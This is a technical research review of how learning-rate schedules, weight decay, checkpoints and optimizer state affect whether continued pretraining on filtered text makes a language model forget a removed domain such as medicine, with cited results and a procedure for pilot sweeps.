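Rewarming the learning rate to its original peak makes unused weights shrink much more. At the low rate of a finished checkpoint, an unused weight would lose a third of its value over the run. With the rate back at 0.0003 and decaying again, it would lose nearly nine-tenths. A neuron's contribution could fall even further, because both its incoming and its outgoing weights shrink. If each falls to 11 per cent of its original value, the neuron contributes only about 1 per cent of what it did before, assuming its output is roughly proportional to its input.

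Medicine probably shares most of its weights with other subjects, which limits how selectively decay can remove it. A weight that helps to predict a drug's name may also help with chemistry or with rare words in general, and training on the retained text will push it back up whenever decay weakens those predictions. The table therefore shows the most that decay could remove under each schedule.

Normalization weakens the prediction further. Most modern networks include layers that rescale their inputs to a standard size. *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses* (Li, Lyu and Arora, 2020) studies how this affects weight decay. If a network is fully normalized, multiplying its weights by any positive number leaves its output unchanged, so decay can shrink the weights indefinitely without removing any knowledge.

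Language models are only partly normalized. In the models of Ibrahim and colleagues, normalization acts on the input to each part of a layer, which then adds its output to a running sum. If all the contributions to the sum shrink together, the next normalization roughly cancels the change. But if training on the retained text maintains most of them while the medical ones decay, the medical share of the sum falls, and normalization does not restore it.

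Shrinking also makes weights easier to move. In the theory of Li and colleagues, the gradient of a normalized network grows as its weights shrink, so each step changes their direction more. Weight decay and gradient noise eventually balance, and the effective speed of learning then depends on the square root of what they call the intrinsic learning rate, the learning rate times the decay constant. Doubling the peak learning rate would double the intrinsic rate but raise the effective speed at balance by only about 41 per cent.

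Li and colleagues also conjecture that, after a number of steps proportional to 1 divided by the intrinsic rate, a normalized network's outputs depend on the current settings and no longer on its earlier history. With a decay constant of 0.1, that quotient is about 33,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003 and about 333,000 at 0.00003. If this held for language models, a long enough run on filtered text would end with the same behaviour as the reference model, which trained on filtered text from the start.

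The evidence for the conjecture comes from small image classifiers. In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained a four-layer network on handwritten digits under three schedules, with 500 runs of each, and the error rates were almost the same once the intrinsic rates were equal. But all three schedules used the same data throughout, so the experiment did not test whether a network forgets data that has been removed. The theory also concerns plain gradient descent, and the proportionality leaves out a constant that could be large. After a little over two of these units of training on SlimPajama, the model of Ibrahim and colleagues still predicted the Pile better than a model that had never trained on it.

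### Competition for capacity

A model can store only a limited amount of information. Marek and colleagues cite estimates of 2 to 4 bits per parameter for modern language models. A model near that limit has to overwrite some of what it has stored to learn something new, but a model with spare capacity can learn without forgetting.

They illustrated this with a model of 6 million parameters. One version trained on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the efficient amount when the aim is to limit training compute, and another trained on 17,000. They then trained both further on Spanish, with a penalty on changes to the models' existing predictions. The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily trained one could improve at Spanish only by getting somewhat worse at English.

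Marek and colleagues found that models of the same size forgot more after longer pretraining. When they pretrained models of different sizes to the same loss, the larger ones forgot less. Larger models also forgot less when training moved from general educational text to mathematics, although replaying old data reduced forgetting more than increasing model size did.

A small model trained for a very long time is therefore the most promising starting point for a developer who wants forgetting. Marek and colleagues note that developers use up to 60,000 training tokens per parameter for some models meant to be cheap to run. Ibrahim and colleagues' smaller model had about 740 tokens per parameter, and their larger one had about 31. Capacity may be one reason the larger model closed less of the gap after the switch to SlimPajama, though the two models differ in other ways.

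Limited capacity causes forgetting only if new information competes for the space. Familiar retained text brings little new information, so training on it is unlikely to overwrite much medical knowledge, even in a full model. When new information does compete, the model should lose the removed domain first, because no remaining text restores it. But Marek and colleagues measured the loss of English or of the general pretraining text, so we can only infer how much the overwriting would concentrate on one filtered subject.

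### Shared features hold knowledge in place

Most of what a model uses to predict medical text also helps it predict other text, so it keeps using that knowledge on the retained text. Gupta and colleagues saw this kind of overlap between two general collections. A model trained from scratch on SlimPajama steadily improved on the Pile without training on it.

Shared weights can also help a model recover lost knowledge. In a control experiment, Gupta and colleagues rewarmed a model on the Pile. Perplexity (another measure of prediction error) rose on both the Pile and SlimPajama, then partly fell back, and the two values plotted against each other followed nearly a straight line. They suggest that the weights climbed out of a minimum and returned towards the same one as the learning rate fell. If medical knowledge depends on the same weights, it may also return as they settle, without any medical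 text in the training data.

In theory, a model can stop training on some data and forget none of it. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning* for a linear model with more weights than training examples. They first fitted the model to all the data, choosing the smallest weights that gave an exact fit. They then fine-tuned it on only the retained examples, which they modelled as moving to the closest weights that fit those examples exactly. The loss on the removed examples stayed at zero, while a model fitted only to the retained examples from the start had a positive loss on the removed ones.

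The original weights already fit every retained example, so the closest solution is to leave them unchanged. Ding and colleagues proved this both when the retained and forgotten data use separate features and when they share some.

But the theorem assumes an exact fit, which rules out nearly everything that causes forgetting in a language model. With an exact fit, the gradient on every batch of retained data is zero, so training adds no noise and doesn't push the weights in any consistent direction. Nothing competes for capacity, because everything already fits. Language models are far from an exact fit. Even efficient pretraining uses 7 to 20 tokens per parameter, by the figures in Marek and colleagues, so there are more predictions to fit than weights, and a typical loss of about 2 nats leaves nonzero gradients on every batch.

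Moving to the closest solution also rules out weight decay. Suppose that the forgotten data have their own weights and that decay is added to the same linear model. The retained examples then hold their own weights nearly in place, while the weights for the forgotten examples shrink by the fractions in the decay table. If a share f of those weights is left, the squared error on the forgotten examples is (1 − f)² times that of the model that never saw them. A constant learning rate of 0.00003 would close 11 per cent of the gap, cosine decay from 0.0003 would close 79 per cent, and cosine decay from 0.0006 would close 97 per cent. (The 79 per cent matches the figure for the smaller model of Ibrahim and colleagues only by coincidence, since that run replaced a whole collection of text.)

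In this version, if the two sets shared features, the retained data would maintain the weights that both use, and the model would approach the reference, which has learned those features too. The calculation shows that the theorem's conclusion depends on leaving out decay. It doesn't show that a real model would forget this much, because it assumes separate weights, which favours forgetting as strongly as the theorem's assumptions oppose it.

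Ding and colleagues also tested networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network retrained without one class misclassified every image of that class, while a network fine-tuned on the retained data misclassified only 8 per cent. Accuracy on the test images was almost the same, at 94.4 per cent for the fine-tuned network and 94.8 for the retrained one. The fine-tuning took about 3 per cent as long as the retraining, so the result is good evidence that a short run on retained data removes little. It is weaker evidence of what a run as long as pretraining would remove.

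### How much widely used models forget

Experiments designed to study forgetting may exaggerate it. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared nearly 30 further-trained models with their starting checkpoints on 12 public benchmarks. They counted the questions that each model answered correctly before the training and wrongly afterwards, then subtracted the number expected from guessing. For example, if accuracy on four-option questions falls from 60 to 55 per cent, about 6 in every 100 questions would change from right to wrong by chance.

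Some of the models, such as the Qwen2.5 models for programming and mathematics, had gone through continued pretraining on a specialist domain. They forgot a low to moderate amount, spread across subjects. The mathematics models forgot significantly more, and larger models forgot somewhat less. This suggests that large amounts of further training do not necessarily erase general knowledge, although the models' developers were trying to make them more useful and had no reason to encourage forgetting.

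A model can also answer wrongly when it still has the knowledge. Harmon and colleagues examined the errors by hand and found that the specialised models often followed instructions less well. For instance, a programming model asked who had been president of the United States might reply and then continue with code, sometimes with the answer embedded in it. Showing the model a few examples of the expected format reduced the problem. A developer who tested such a model with only one prompt format could mistake a change in how it answers for forgetting.

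## Choosing how high to raise the learning rate

Pretraining ends at a low learning rate, usually a tenth of the peak. A developer who resumes training can stay at that rate, return to the old peak or go above it. Gupta et al. (2023) and Ibrahim et al. (2024), two studies by largely the same team, compared these options on small models.

### Five schedules compared

Gupta and colleagues trained Pythia 410M, a public model pretrained on the Pile, on 297 billion tokens of SlimPajama. Ibrahim and colleagues switched their 405-million-parameter model to either SlimPajama or German web text, as in the earlier comparison. Neither team used replay in these sweeps. The learning rate for Ibrahim and colleagues' model had peaked at 0.0003 during pretraining and ended at 0.00003.

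From that checkpoint, Ibrahim and colleagues tried five schedules. One run stayed at 0.00003. Another warmed up to 0.0003 and held that rate to the end. The other three warmed up to 0.00015, 0.0003 or 0.0006 and then followed a cosine decay to a tenth of the peak. The table gives the final losses and the share of the gap closed, calculated from those losses as before.

| Learning rate | Pile loss after SlimPajama | Share of the gap closed | SlimPajama loss | Pile loss after German | Share of the gap closed | German loss |
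|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.42 | 74% | 2.55 | 3.22 | 58% | 1.21 |
| Peak 0.00015 | 2.43 | 76% | 2.51 | 3.47 | 72% | 1.13 |
| Peak 0.0003 | 2.44 | 79% | 2.50 | 3.56 | 77% | 1.11 |
| Peak 0.0006 | 2.48 | 91% | 2.50 | 3.63 | 81% | 1.11 |

The constant row is probably the run at 0.00003. Ibrahim and colleagues list one constant-rate run without giving its rate, but they write that the run at 0.00003 forgot the least.

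A higher peak gave more forgetting in both switches, as Gupta and colleagues also found. Loss on the new text, SlimPajama, fell from 2.55 to 2.50 as the peak rose to 0.0003, then stayed there when the peak doubled again. Someone updating a model therefore has little reason to go beyond the old peak. The last row looks attractive for forgetting, though, because the model forgot more of the Pile with no visible increase in loss on the new text.

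The run that kept the learning rate at 0.0003 to the end finished with a higher loss on SlimPajama than the run that stayed at 0.00003 throughout, because its weights could not settle. A high learning rate has to come down again before anyone can judge the model.

The peak also matters less than the range of rates might suggest. Going from a constant 0.00003 to a peak of 0.0006 multiplies the average learning rate by eleven, but the rise in Pile loss grew by only about a quarter in the English switch (from 0.25 to 0.31 nats) and by two-fifths in the German one (from 1.05 to 1.46). Training at the constant low rate for as long as pretraining had already produced most of this rise.

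Weight decay cannot explain that. In the simple linear case from the previous section, decay at a constant 0.00003 closes about 11 per cent of the gap, while the real run closed around 74 per cent. Gradients from the new text probably caused most of the forgetting. A run on filtered text has much less new text to learn, so this part of the forgetting should shrink. The part that does depend on the rate may then make up a larger share of the total, so the choice of peak would matter more in a filtered run than in these sweeps, even though the total forgetting would be smaller.

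### What rewarming does without any change of data

Ibrahim and colleagues repeated and extended Gupta and colleagues' control experiment to separate lost knowledge of the Pile from general disturbance. They rewarmed the checkpoint but kept training on the Pile. Every rewarmed model got worse at the Pile, while the one that kept its low learning rate did not. The table compares the peak increase in Pile loss, in nats, with and without a change of data.

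| Peak learning rate | Training continues on the Pile | Training switches to SlimPajama | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 0.0006 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Doubling the peak learning rate added 0.10 nats to the rise in loss in both cases, but the part due to the change of data stayed at 0.25 nats. The extra damage at that point in training was therefore entirely unselective, and the ratio of total to general damage fell from 3.5 to 2.25.

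For a developer who wants to remove one subject, this is the most important measurement in either study, and it is discouraging. A filtered run would probably do worse, because the 0.25 nats came from replacing a whole corpus, and removing a few per cent of the documents should produce much less. The disturbance of 0.10 or 0.20 nats comes from the rate itself, so there is no reason to expect it to shrink when less of the data changes. If filtering out medicine contributed 0.05 nats at the highest point, a peak rate of 0.0006 would cause four times as much general damage as selective forgetting.

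The subtraction is imprecise because Ibrahim and colleagues give these rises as round figures. If each is accurate only to the nearest 0.05, the two differences could lie anywhere between 0.20 and 0.30, and the higher rate could have added as much as 0.10 nats of selective forgetting without it appearing in the rounded figures. Subtracting also assumes that the two kinds of damage can be added together.

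The figures are also temporary maxima. By the end of the SlimPajama runs, the rise in Pile loss had fallen from 0.35 to 0.27 at the lower peak and from 0.45 to 0.31 at the higher one. The higher peak's extra forgetting therefore shrank from 0.10 nats to 0.04 after the decay. Whether those 0.04 nats were selective depends on the final losses of the two control runs, which stayed on the Pile. If both finished at the same loss, the higher peak produced 0.04 nats of selective forgetting, about 12 per cent of the gap. If the run at 0.0006 finished 0.04 nats worse than the run at 0.0003, it produced none. Ibrahim and colleagues show the control runs only for their first 100 billion tokens, so the question remains open.

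The equal SlimPajama losses in the first table do not rule out general damage either. That text was new to the model, and its loss started at 2.70 with 0.20 nats to fall. A drop that large can hide a good deal of damage. The model already knows the retained text, so the same damage would raise the retained loss.

Finally, each setting had a single run. Ibrahim and colleagues think chance played a small part, because each batch held more than 2 million tokens and every run read the text in the same order. This argument is reasonable for differences of 0.10 nats but weaker for differences of 0.01.

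### The length of the warmup

The warmup matters much less than the peak. Both teams tried warmups of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2 per cent of the planned steps and compared the runs after 50 billion tokens. Gupta and colleagues found that the runs ended up close together on both the old text and the new, though they had expected a longer warmup to smooth the transition. Ibrahim and colleagues saw the same after the switch to German. Shorter warmups caused faster forgetting at first because the rate climbed sooner.

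Ibrahim and colleagues put the temporary spike in loss without a warmup down to three things happening at once: a large initial rate, noisy gradients from unfamiliar text, and an optimizer that had just lost its running averages. (They reset the optimizer at the start of each run, because public checkpoints rarely include its state. Keeping the state made no difference after 40 billion tokens.)

The evidence is against using the spike to make the model forget, since the effect had faded by the time of the comparison. A warmup of 1 per cent is a safe default. In the SlimPajama runs, that was about 1,300 steps, or 3 billion tokens.

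### Rates before and during further training

Marek and colleagues studied the same setting in May 2026, with much smaller models but a more systematic design. They pretrained models of 6 million parameters on English at various learning rates, stopping each when its loss reached 3.2 nats. Then they trained each model on Spanish at various rates until it reached a fixed Spanish loss, so that all the models had learned the same amount of Spanish when their English was compared.

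A high learning rate while learning Spanish increased the forgetting of English, as in the larger studies, but a high rate during pretraining reduced it. The usual explanation is that high rates favour flat minima, which also limited forgetting in the digit experiments of Mirzadeh and colleagues. A developer should therefore find out the checkpoint's pretraining learning rate. A model pretrained at an unusually high rate will probably forget the removed domain less readily, so a peak rate that worked on another model may cause less forgetting in it.

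Lowering the second rate stopped helping once it was low enough. Below that point, halving the rate doubled the number of steps needed to reach the Spanish target and left the forgetting unchanged. In that range the result depends only on the product of rate and steps, so raising the rate just saves compute.

If a developer training on filtered text quadruples the learning rate and cuts the number of steps to a quarter, the product of the two stays the same, and so does total weight decay. But random drift doubles, because it grows with the rate times the square root of the number of steps (4 × √¼ = 2). If forgetting comes mainly from decay or steady gradients, the higher rate will produce the same amount of forgetting in fewer steps. If it comes mainly from random drift, the higher rate will produce more forgetting for the same product. Two pilot runs with the same product but different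 rates would show which case applies.

In another experiment, Marek and colleagues mixed English sequences into each Spanish batch and trained at a high rate, with more encouraging results than the subtraction. The model reached the Spanish target much faster and avoided most of the forgetting that the high rate otherwise caused. So a high rate does its lasting damage mainly to abilities that the current batches do not exercise. In a filtered run, the batches exercise everything except the removed domain.

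The comparison is limited because Marek and colleagues replayed English as a whole. They did not leave out one subject and check whether performance on that subject alone declined. Medicine also shares far more with the rest of English than English shares with Spanish, so replaying other English text might preserve much of the model's medical knowledge even if medical text is left out.

### Retained text alone as an unlearning baseline

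Bu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*, place the familiar baseline of training only on the retained data at one end of a family of objectives:

objective = c × (loss on retained data) − (1 − c) × (loss on the data to forget)

Training minimises this quantity. With c = 1, the model trains only on retained data, and with c = 0, training only raises the loss on the unwanted data. Bu and colleagues give results for c = 0.9 but not for c = 1. The two settings are close, though c = 0.9 should cause somewhat more forgetting because a tenth of the weight goes to raising the loss on the unwanted data.

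The test used TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors, and the models had to forget a tenth of it. Before unlearning, all five models reproduced the unwanted answers almost perfectly and scored almost perfectly on the retained questions, so every score started at about 1. The table shows the scores after unlearning.

| Model | Reproduction of the unwanted answers | Score on retained questions |
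|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Falcon-1B | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| GPT2-XL | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Llama2-7B | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.00 | 1.00 |

No model forgot only the removed domain. Three kept most of it, and the two that forgot it lost more than half of their score on everything else. A run with c = 1 would presumably have forgotten even less.

The learning rate strongly influenced which of these outcomes a model reached. Bu and colleagues replaced their hand-tuned rate with an automatic one. Every ten steps, the automatic procedure measures the loss slightly ahead of and behind the current weights and picks the rate that should lower the retained loss most. For Phi-1.5 with c = 0.9, this change reduced reproduction of the unwanted answers from 0.81 to 0.20, but the score on retained questions fell by almost as much, from 0.99 to 0.42. Their own method, which scales the two gradients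 to equal length, was also sensitive to the choice of fixed rate. At 0.00001 it failed to unlearn, and at 0.0001 the score on retained data dropped to about half.

These are short fine-tuning runs on a few facts that the models had only just memorised, and the retained questions share the same narrow style. They are therefore weak evidence about forgetting a subject that a model learned over hundreds of billions of tokens. But the results are consistent with the subtraction above and with the image experiments of Ding and colleagues, where a brief run on retained data removed little.

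The mathematics in the paper also shows why there might be a useful range of rates. Bu and colleagues expand each loss to second order around the current weights. Setting c = 1 in that expansion gives the effect of one step of plain gradient descent on the retained data:

change in retained loss ≈ −η‖g_R‖² + ½η² g_Rᵀ H_R g_R

change in removed-domain loss ≈ −η g_F·g_R + ½η² g_Rᵀ H_F g_R

Here η is the learning rate, g_R and g_F are the gradients of the retained and removed-domain losses, and H_R and H_F are the matching Hessians. The first term on each line grows with the rate and the second with its square. If the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, because medicine and the other subjects share features, a small step on retained text improves medicine as well. A larger step makes medicine worse once the squared term takes over, which happens at

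η = 2 g_F·g_R / (g_Rᵀ H_F g_R)

The retained loss starts to rise when the learning rate exceeds 2‖g_R‖² / (g_Rᵀ H_R g_R). Selective forgetting needs a rate between the removed domain's threshold and this one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 0.0004 for medicine and 0.0008 for retained text. A rate of 0.0002 would lower both losses, 0.0006 would raise the medicine loss while still lowering the retained loss, and 0.001 would raise both. If the retained threshold were the lower one, any rate that raised the medicine loss would also raise the retained loss.

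At a fully settled checkpoint the two gradients oppose each other, so the first term alone raises medical loss at any learning rate. This balance may change later in the run. Bu and colleagues checked the formula's quadratic shape on a model of about a billion parameters, and it fitted well in most steps. But the formula covers one step of plain gradient descent, so with AdamW the thresholds have to be found by experiment.

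### A procedure for picking the peak

The measurements above support a sweep over a fairly narrow range, with the unfiltered control as the judge.

1. **Express every rate as a multiple of the peak used in pretraining.** The right absolute value differs between models. Ibrahim and colleagues' list of final losses, for example, gives a peak of 0.00012 for their 10-billion-parameter model, although their text gives 0.0003 for both sizes.
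2. **Start with four settings:** a constant rate at the end value of pretraining (a tenth of the old peak), and rewarming to half, one and two times the old peak, each with a warmup of 1 per cent. Ibrahim and colleagues covered this range. They did not go above twice the old peak, so anything higher is a step into unmeasured territory.
3. **Run each setting with its unfiltered control,** and repeat at least one pair with a different order of the text. The repeat shows how much two identical settings differ by chance.
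4. **Compare the runs after the final decay.** The temporary rise in the experiments of Ibrahim and colleagues overstated the lasting one by up to 0.14 nats, and by more at the higher peak.
5. **Stop a run that becomes unstable.** Some rise in loss during the warmup is normal. A retained loss that keeps climbing after the warmup, or jumps repeatedly and settles higher each time, is a warning that the rate is past its threshold. So is a gradient that hits its length limit on most steps (both teams capped it at 1.0). A control that is still well above its starting loss after the decay has suffered damage that the schedule did not repair.

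A developer should compare the surviving runs on selective forgetting, which is how much higher the removed-domain loss is in the filtered run than in its control. A developer should reject a higher rate if it does not increase selective forgetting by more than the chance variation from step 3. In the temporary figures of Ibrahim and colleagues, selective forgetting is 0.25 nats at both rates, so the peak of 0.0006 fails this test. A rate also fails if it pushes retained loss over the limit set before training, however much the model forgets.

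A pilot might produce these results (the numbers are invented), with a chance variation of 0.02 nats and a limit of 0.05 on the rise in general loss:

| Peak, relative to pretraining | Selective forgetting of medicine | Rise in general loss |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at one tenth | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Half | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Same | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Double | 0.15 | 0.08 |

The developer should raise the learning rate to its old peak and no higher. Doubling that peak quadruples the general damage and adds only 0.01 nats of selective forgetting, a difference within chance.

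The higher peak would pass if the last row had shown 0.20 nats of selective forgetting and a 0.04 rise in general loss. Even then, the developer should compare it with a run at the old peak with twice as many steps, because under the product rule of Marek and colleagues the slower run might forget as much. If it does, the higher rate is still worth using to save compute, provided the general damage is no larger. If the disturbance from rewarming turns out to be the main source of damage at every rate, the next thing to try is a schedule that avoids rewarming.

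## Choosing the starting checkpoint, the length of training and the final decay

Rewarming disturbs a model because its pretraining ended at a lowered learning rate. A developer who still has a checkpoint from before that decay can instead keep the rate where it was and lower it once, after the model has forgotten the domain. The starting checkpoint, the length of training and the final decay are then parts of one schedule.

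### The starting checkpoint

People who download a model usually have only its final checkpoint. The model's developer may also have one from just before the learning rate was lowered, and others from so early in training that the model knew little medicine.

An earlier checkpoint has less to forget, but starting from one can produce a worse model. Gupta and colleagues continued training on SlimPajama from three points in the pretraining of Pythia 410M: the last checkpoint (after 143,000 steps), an early one with a Pile loss of about 2.5, and one in between. They hoped that the earlier checkpoints would adapt faster, but an earlier start gave higher loss on both SlimPajama and the Pile. A developer who wants forgetting might welcome the higher Pile loss, but the higher SlimPajama loss shows that the model was less well trained.

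*Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models* (Wang, Tissue and colleagues, 2025) describes a critical point that helps to decide whether a checkpoint is early enough. The critical point is the loss on the old text that a model trained only on the new text would eventually reach. If a checkpoint's loss on the old text is above that level, further training on the new text will eventually lower it. If the loss is below that level, training on the new text alone can't return it to its starting value. In a filtered run, the critical point is the reference model's loss on medicine, so a checkpoint with a higher loss on medicine has nothing to forget.

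Such a checkpoint comes very early. Rathi and Radford's filtered models predicted medical text about as well as unfiltered models trained with between 1/30 and 1/7,000 of the compute. This comparison is rough because it uses models of different sizes rather than stages of one run, but it suggests that a model passes the reference level within the first few per cent of pretraining. Starting there would mean repeating nearly all of pretraining.

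The checkpoint from just before the decay is more practical. In *DeepSeek-Coder-V2*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024) took an "intermediate checkpoint" of DeepSeek-V2 after 4.2 trillion tokens and trained it on 6 trillion more, 60 per cent of them source code. They do not give the checkpoint's learning rate, but Ibrahim and colleagues report that it had not yet decayed. The new run had its own warmup of 2,000 steps and a cosine decay to a tenth of the peak. Zhu and colleagues report that general language performance stayed comparable to DeepSeek-V2's. An undecayed starting point therefore doesn't cause much forgetting by itself, at least when 30 per cent of the new text comes from the old dataset.

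Some developers now deliberately end pretraining at a non-zero learning rate. *K2-V2* (2025) did so because its developers had planned further stages. Wang and colleagues call the ratio of the final rate to the peak rate the model's loss potential. In their experiments, models with a higher loss potential reached a lower loss on new text, with or without rewarming, and the researchers urge developers to release models like these.

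A checkpoint saved before the learning rate decays is useful for forgetting because it can train at a high rate from the first step without a jump. But its loss is higher than a finished model's, so using that loss as the starting value understates forgetting. Suppose medical loss is 2.30 nats at the high rate and would be 2.20 after a decay (the numbers are invented). A filtered run that ends at 2.28 after its own decay seems to have improved by 0.02 nats, but it has forgotten 0.08. The developer should put one copy of the starting checkpoint through the same decay and use its loss as the starting value.

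### Keeping or resetting the optimizer's state

Resetting the optimizer clears the two running averages that AdamW keeps for each weight. On the first step, both averages come from a single gradient, so the ratio AdamW uses to scale the step is 1 or −1 and nearly every weight moves by the full learning rate. With the old averages, a weight whose gradient keeps changing sign would barely move.

Keeping or resetting the optimizer state has only a brief effect. Gupta and colleagues used a decay factor of 0.95 for the average of squared gradients, so less than 1 per cent of the old average remains after 100 steps even without a reset. With a factor of 0.999, which is also common, 37 per cent would remain after 1,000 steps. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, reset the optimizer state of OLMo, an open language model,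 before some of their runs. Training was unstable for the first steps but soon settled, and the overall behaviour did not change. Ibrahim and colleagues had similarly found that keeping the state made no difference after 40 billion tokens.

Resetting the optimizer state is therefore not a useful way to cause forgetting, because it disturbs every ability at once and the disturbance fades. A developer who has the state should load it, and one who doesn't should include a short warmup.

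### Holding the rate and decaying once

An ordinary cosine schedule needs the total number of steps in advance, because the whole curve depends on it. That is awkward for a developer who doesn't know how long the forgetting will take. The "infinite" schedule that Ibrahim and colleagues proposed removes the requirement by holding the rate constant for as long as needed. It has four phases:

| Phase | Steps | Learning rate at step n |
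|---|---|---|
| Warmup | up to N_w | η_max × n / N_w |
| Cooldown | N_w to N_c | η_const + ½ (η_max − η_const) × (1 + cos(π (n − N_w) / (N_c − N_w))) |
| Constant | N_c to N_d | η_const |
| Annealing | after N_d, for t_a steps | η_const × (η_min / η_const)^((n − N_d) / t_a) |

Here η_max is the peak rate, η_const is the rate held in the constant phase and η_min is the final rate. Singh, Janson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cosine Decay*, print the last exponent with t_a + N_d in the denominator. That is probably a mistake, because the rate would then not reach η_min after t_a steps.

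The developer saves a checkpoint at the end of the constant phase, then anneals one copy for testing or release and continues training the other at η_const on the next dataset. That dataset needs only the constant and annealing phases, with no rewarming.

A simpler variant, the warmup-stable-decay schedule, omits the cooldown and stays at the peak learning rate. *Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* (2026) reports that, on a 2.6-billion-parameter model, this schedule matched or beat cosine decay at every peak rate up to the one the team chose.

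### What repeated rewarming forgets

Singh and colleagues compared the infinite schedule with repeated cosine cycles, which rewarm to the peak for every new dataset. They trained a 570-million-parameter language model on 100 billion tokens each of English web text, code and German, in that order. In the cosine runs, the learning rate fell from 0.0003 to 0.00003 in each cycle, and the infinite runs held it at either 0.0001 or 0.0002.

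After the code stage, every version of the infinite schedule had a lower loss on the English text than repeated cosine. The version at 0.0001 with a long cooldown had the lowest, but its loss on code was slightly higher. The version at 0.0002 roughly matched the cosine run on code and still forgot less English. After the German stage, the infinite runs again had lower losses on both English and code.

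Singh and colleagues trained an image model to reconstruct hidden patches, first on ImageNet (photographs of objects), then on pictures of places and then on satellite images, without replay. After each stage they froze the model and trained a simple classifier on it. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on ImageNet.

| After training on | Repeated cosine | Infinite schedule |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 60.34 | 59.73 |
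| Places | 49.97 | 50.77 |
| Satellite images | 33.39 | 36.38 |

The repeated cosine model lost 27.0 points and the other lost 23.4, although their scores on the dataset they had just finished never differed by more than about 0.6 points. So repeated rewarming causes more forgetting, by about 15 per cent in this case.

A developer who wants forgetting needs to know whether the extra loss was selective. It was in one sense, because it fell on the old data and left the current data almost unharmed. Among the old abilities, though, it was spread widely. On seven English benchmarks after the code stage, the cosine model scored lower than the infinite model at 0.0001 on six. The average scores were:

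| Schedule | Trained on code only | Half of each batch from the English text |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated cosine | 38.6 | 46.4 |
| Infinite, held at 0.0001 | 40.1 | 46.4 |
| Infinite, held at 0.0002 | 39.3 | 46.8 |

The second column is more useful here. When half of each batch exercised the old abilities, the damage from rewarming fell from 0.7–1.5 points to less than half a point. Filtered text also exercises the abilities outside the removed domain, so rewarming might do little lasting harm to general ability. *Beyond Cosine Decay* has no run that leaves out a single subject, so it can't show whether rewarming would have caused extra forgetting of that subject.

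The language comparison also doesn't isolate rewarming. The infinite schedule had already reached a lower loss on the English text in the first stage, so part of its later lead predates the new data. In the vision runs it started slightly behind, which makes that result cleaner. The average learning rate doesn't explain the difference. A cosine decay from 0.0003 to 0.00003 averages 0.000165, and the run at 0.0002 had a higher average unless annealing took up more than about 30 per cent of it. That run still forgot less, which suggests that raising the rate to 0.0003 caused some of the forgetting.

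Repeated learning-rate cycles are worth piloting only alongside their unfiltered controls, since each rise in learning rate also disturbs the control. The cycles help if they widen the gap between the filtered run and its control, measured after the last decay. Otherwise, a single phase at a constant learning rate works as well and is easier to interpret.

### A formula for loss during continued pretraining

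Wang and colleagues fitted a formula to the loss at every step of continued pretraining. They pretrained models of 106 million to 1.7 billion parameters on FineWeb, a web collection, and continued on Knowledge-Pile, a collection of specialist text, or on legal documents. With F for the sum of the learning rates over all steps and D for a measure of how far the rate has come down, the formula is:

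loss = L₀ + A × (F_pre + F_cont)^(−α) − C₁ × D_pre − C₂ × D_cont + B × (1 − (1 + E × F_cont)^(−β))

The subscripts separate pretraining from continued pretraining, and the other letters are constants that the fit supplies. The terms work as follows:

- **Training so far.** The first two terms describe ordinary progress. Loss falls towards L₀ as the rates add up.
- **Annealing.** Each time the rate drops, D grows. A drop adds its own size at every later step, shrinking by a factor of 0.999 per step, so it eventually adds about 1,000 times its size.
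- **Change of data.** The last term starts at zero and approaches B. It is positive for the old text, whose loss rises, and negative for the new text.

All the terms except the last describe the loss the model would have had if the data had stayed the same, which is the loss of the unfiltered control. The last term is the difference between the control and the run on changed data. In a filtered run, this difference is the selective forgetting a developer wants to maximise.

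In one of Wang and colleagues' fits, for models moving from FineWeb to Knowledge-Pile, E is about 99 and the last term is at most about 0.27 nats when training replays no old text. They don't give β a numerical value in that equation. The table sets it to 0.3 for illustration and uses a constant learning rate of 0.0002.

| Steps | Sum of rates | Share of the ceiling | Rise in old-text loss (nats) |
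|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.01 | 19% | 0.05 |
| 500 | 0.1 | 51% | 0.14 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 75% | 0.20 |
| 50,000 | 10 | 87% | 0.23 |

Most of the change comes early, and each further tenfold increase in steps adds less than the one before. This term depends only on the sum of the rates, as in the product rule of Marek and colleagues.

Wang and colleagues also found that the last term was the same for different starting checkpoints and for models from 106 million to 1.7 billion parameters. If that held for a filtered run, the choice of checkpoint would not change selective forgetting. The finding is hard to reconcile with the results of Ibrahim and colleagues and of Marek and colleagues, in which larger models forgot less. Wang and colleagues caution that their models were much smaller than mainstream ones.

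The formula closely fits the loss on both the old and the new text (R² of 0.994 and 0.999), but a removed domain belongs to neither. For text outside both datasets, Wang and colleagues predict the loss as a weighted sum of the old-text and new-text losses. This worked almost perfectly on text such as arXiv papers, books and Stack Exchange posts, though they warn that it may not always work.

For a filtered domain, the weights follow from arithmetic. With medicine at 5 per cent of the old text, as in the earlier example, rearranging the total loss gives:

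medical loss = 20 × (old-text loss) − 19 × (retained loss)

This is exact but nearly useless for forecasting. If the two predictions were each off by 0.01 nats in opposite directions, the medical loss would be off by 0.39 nats, which is probably more than the whole effect.

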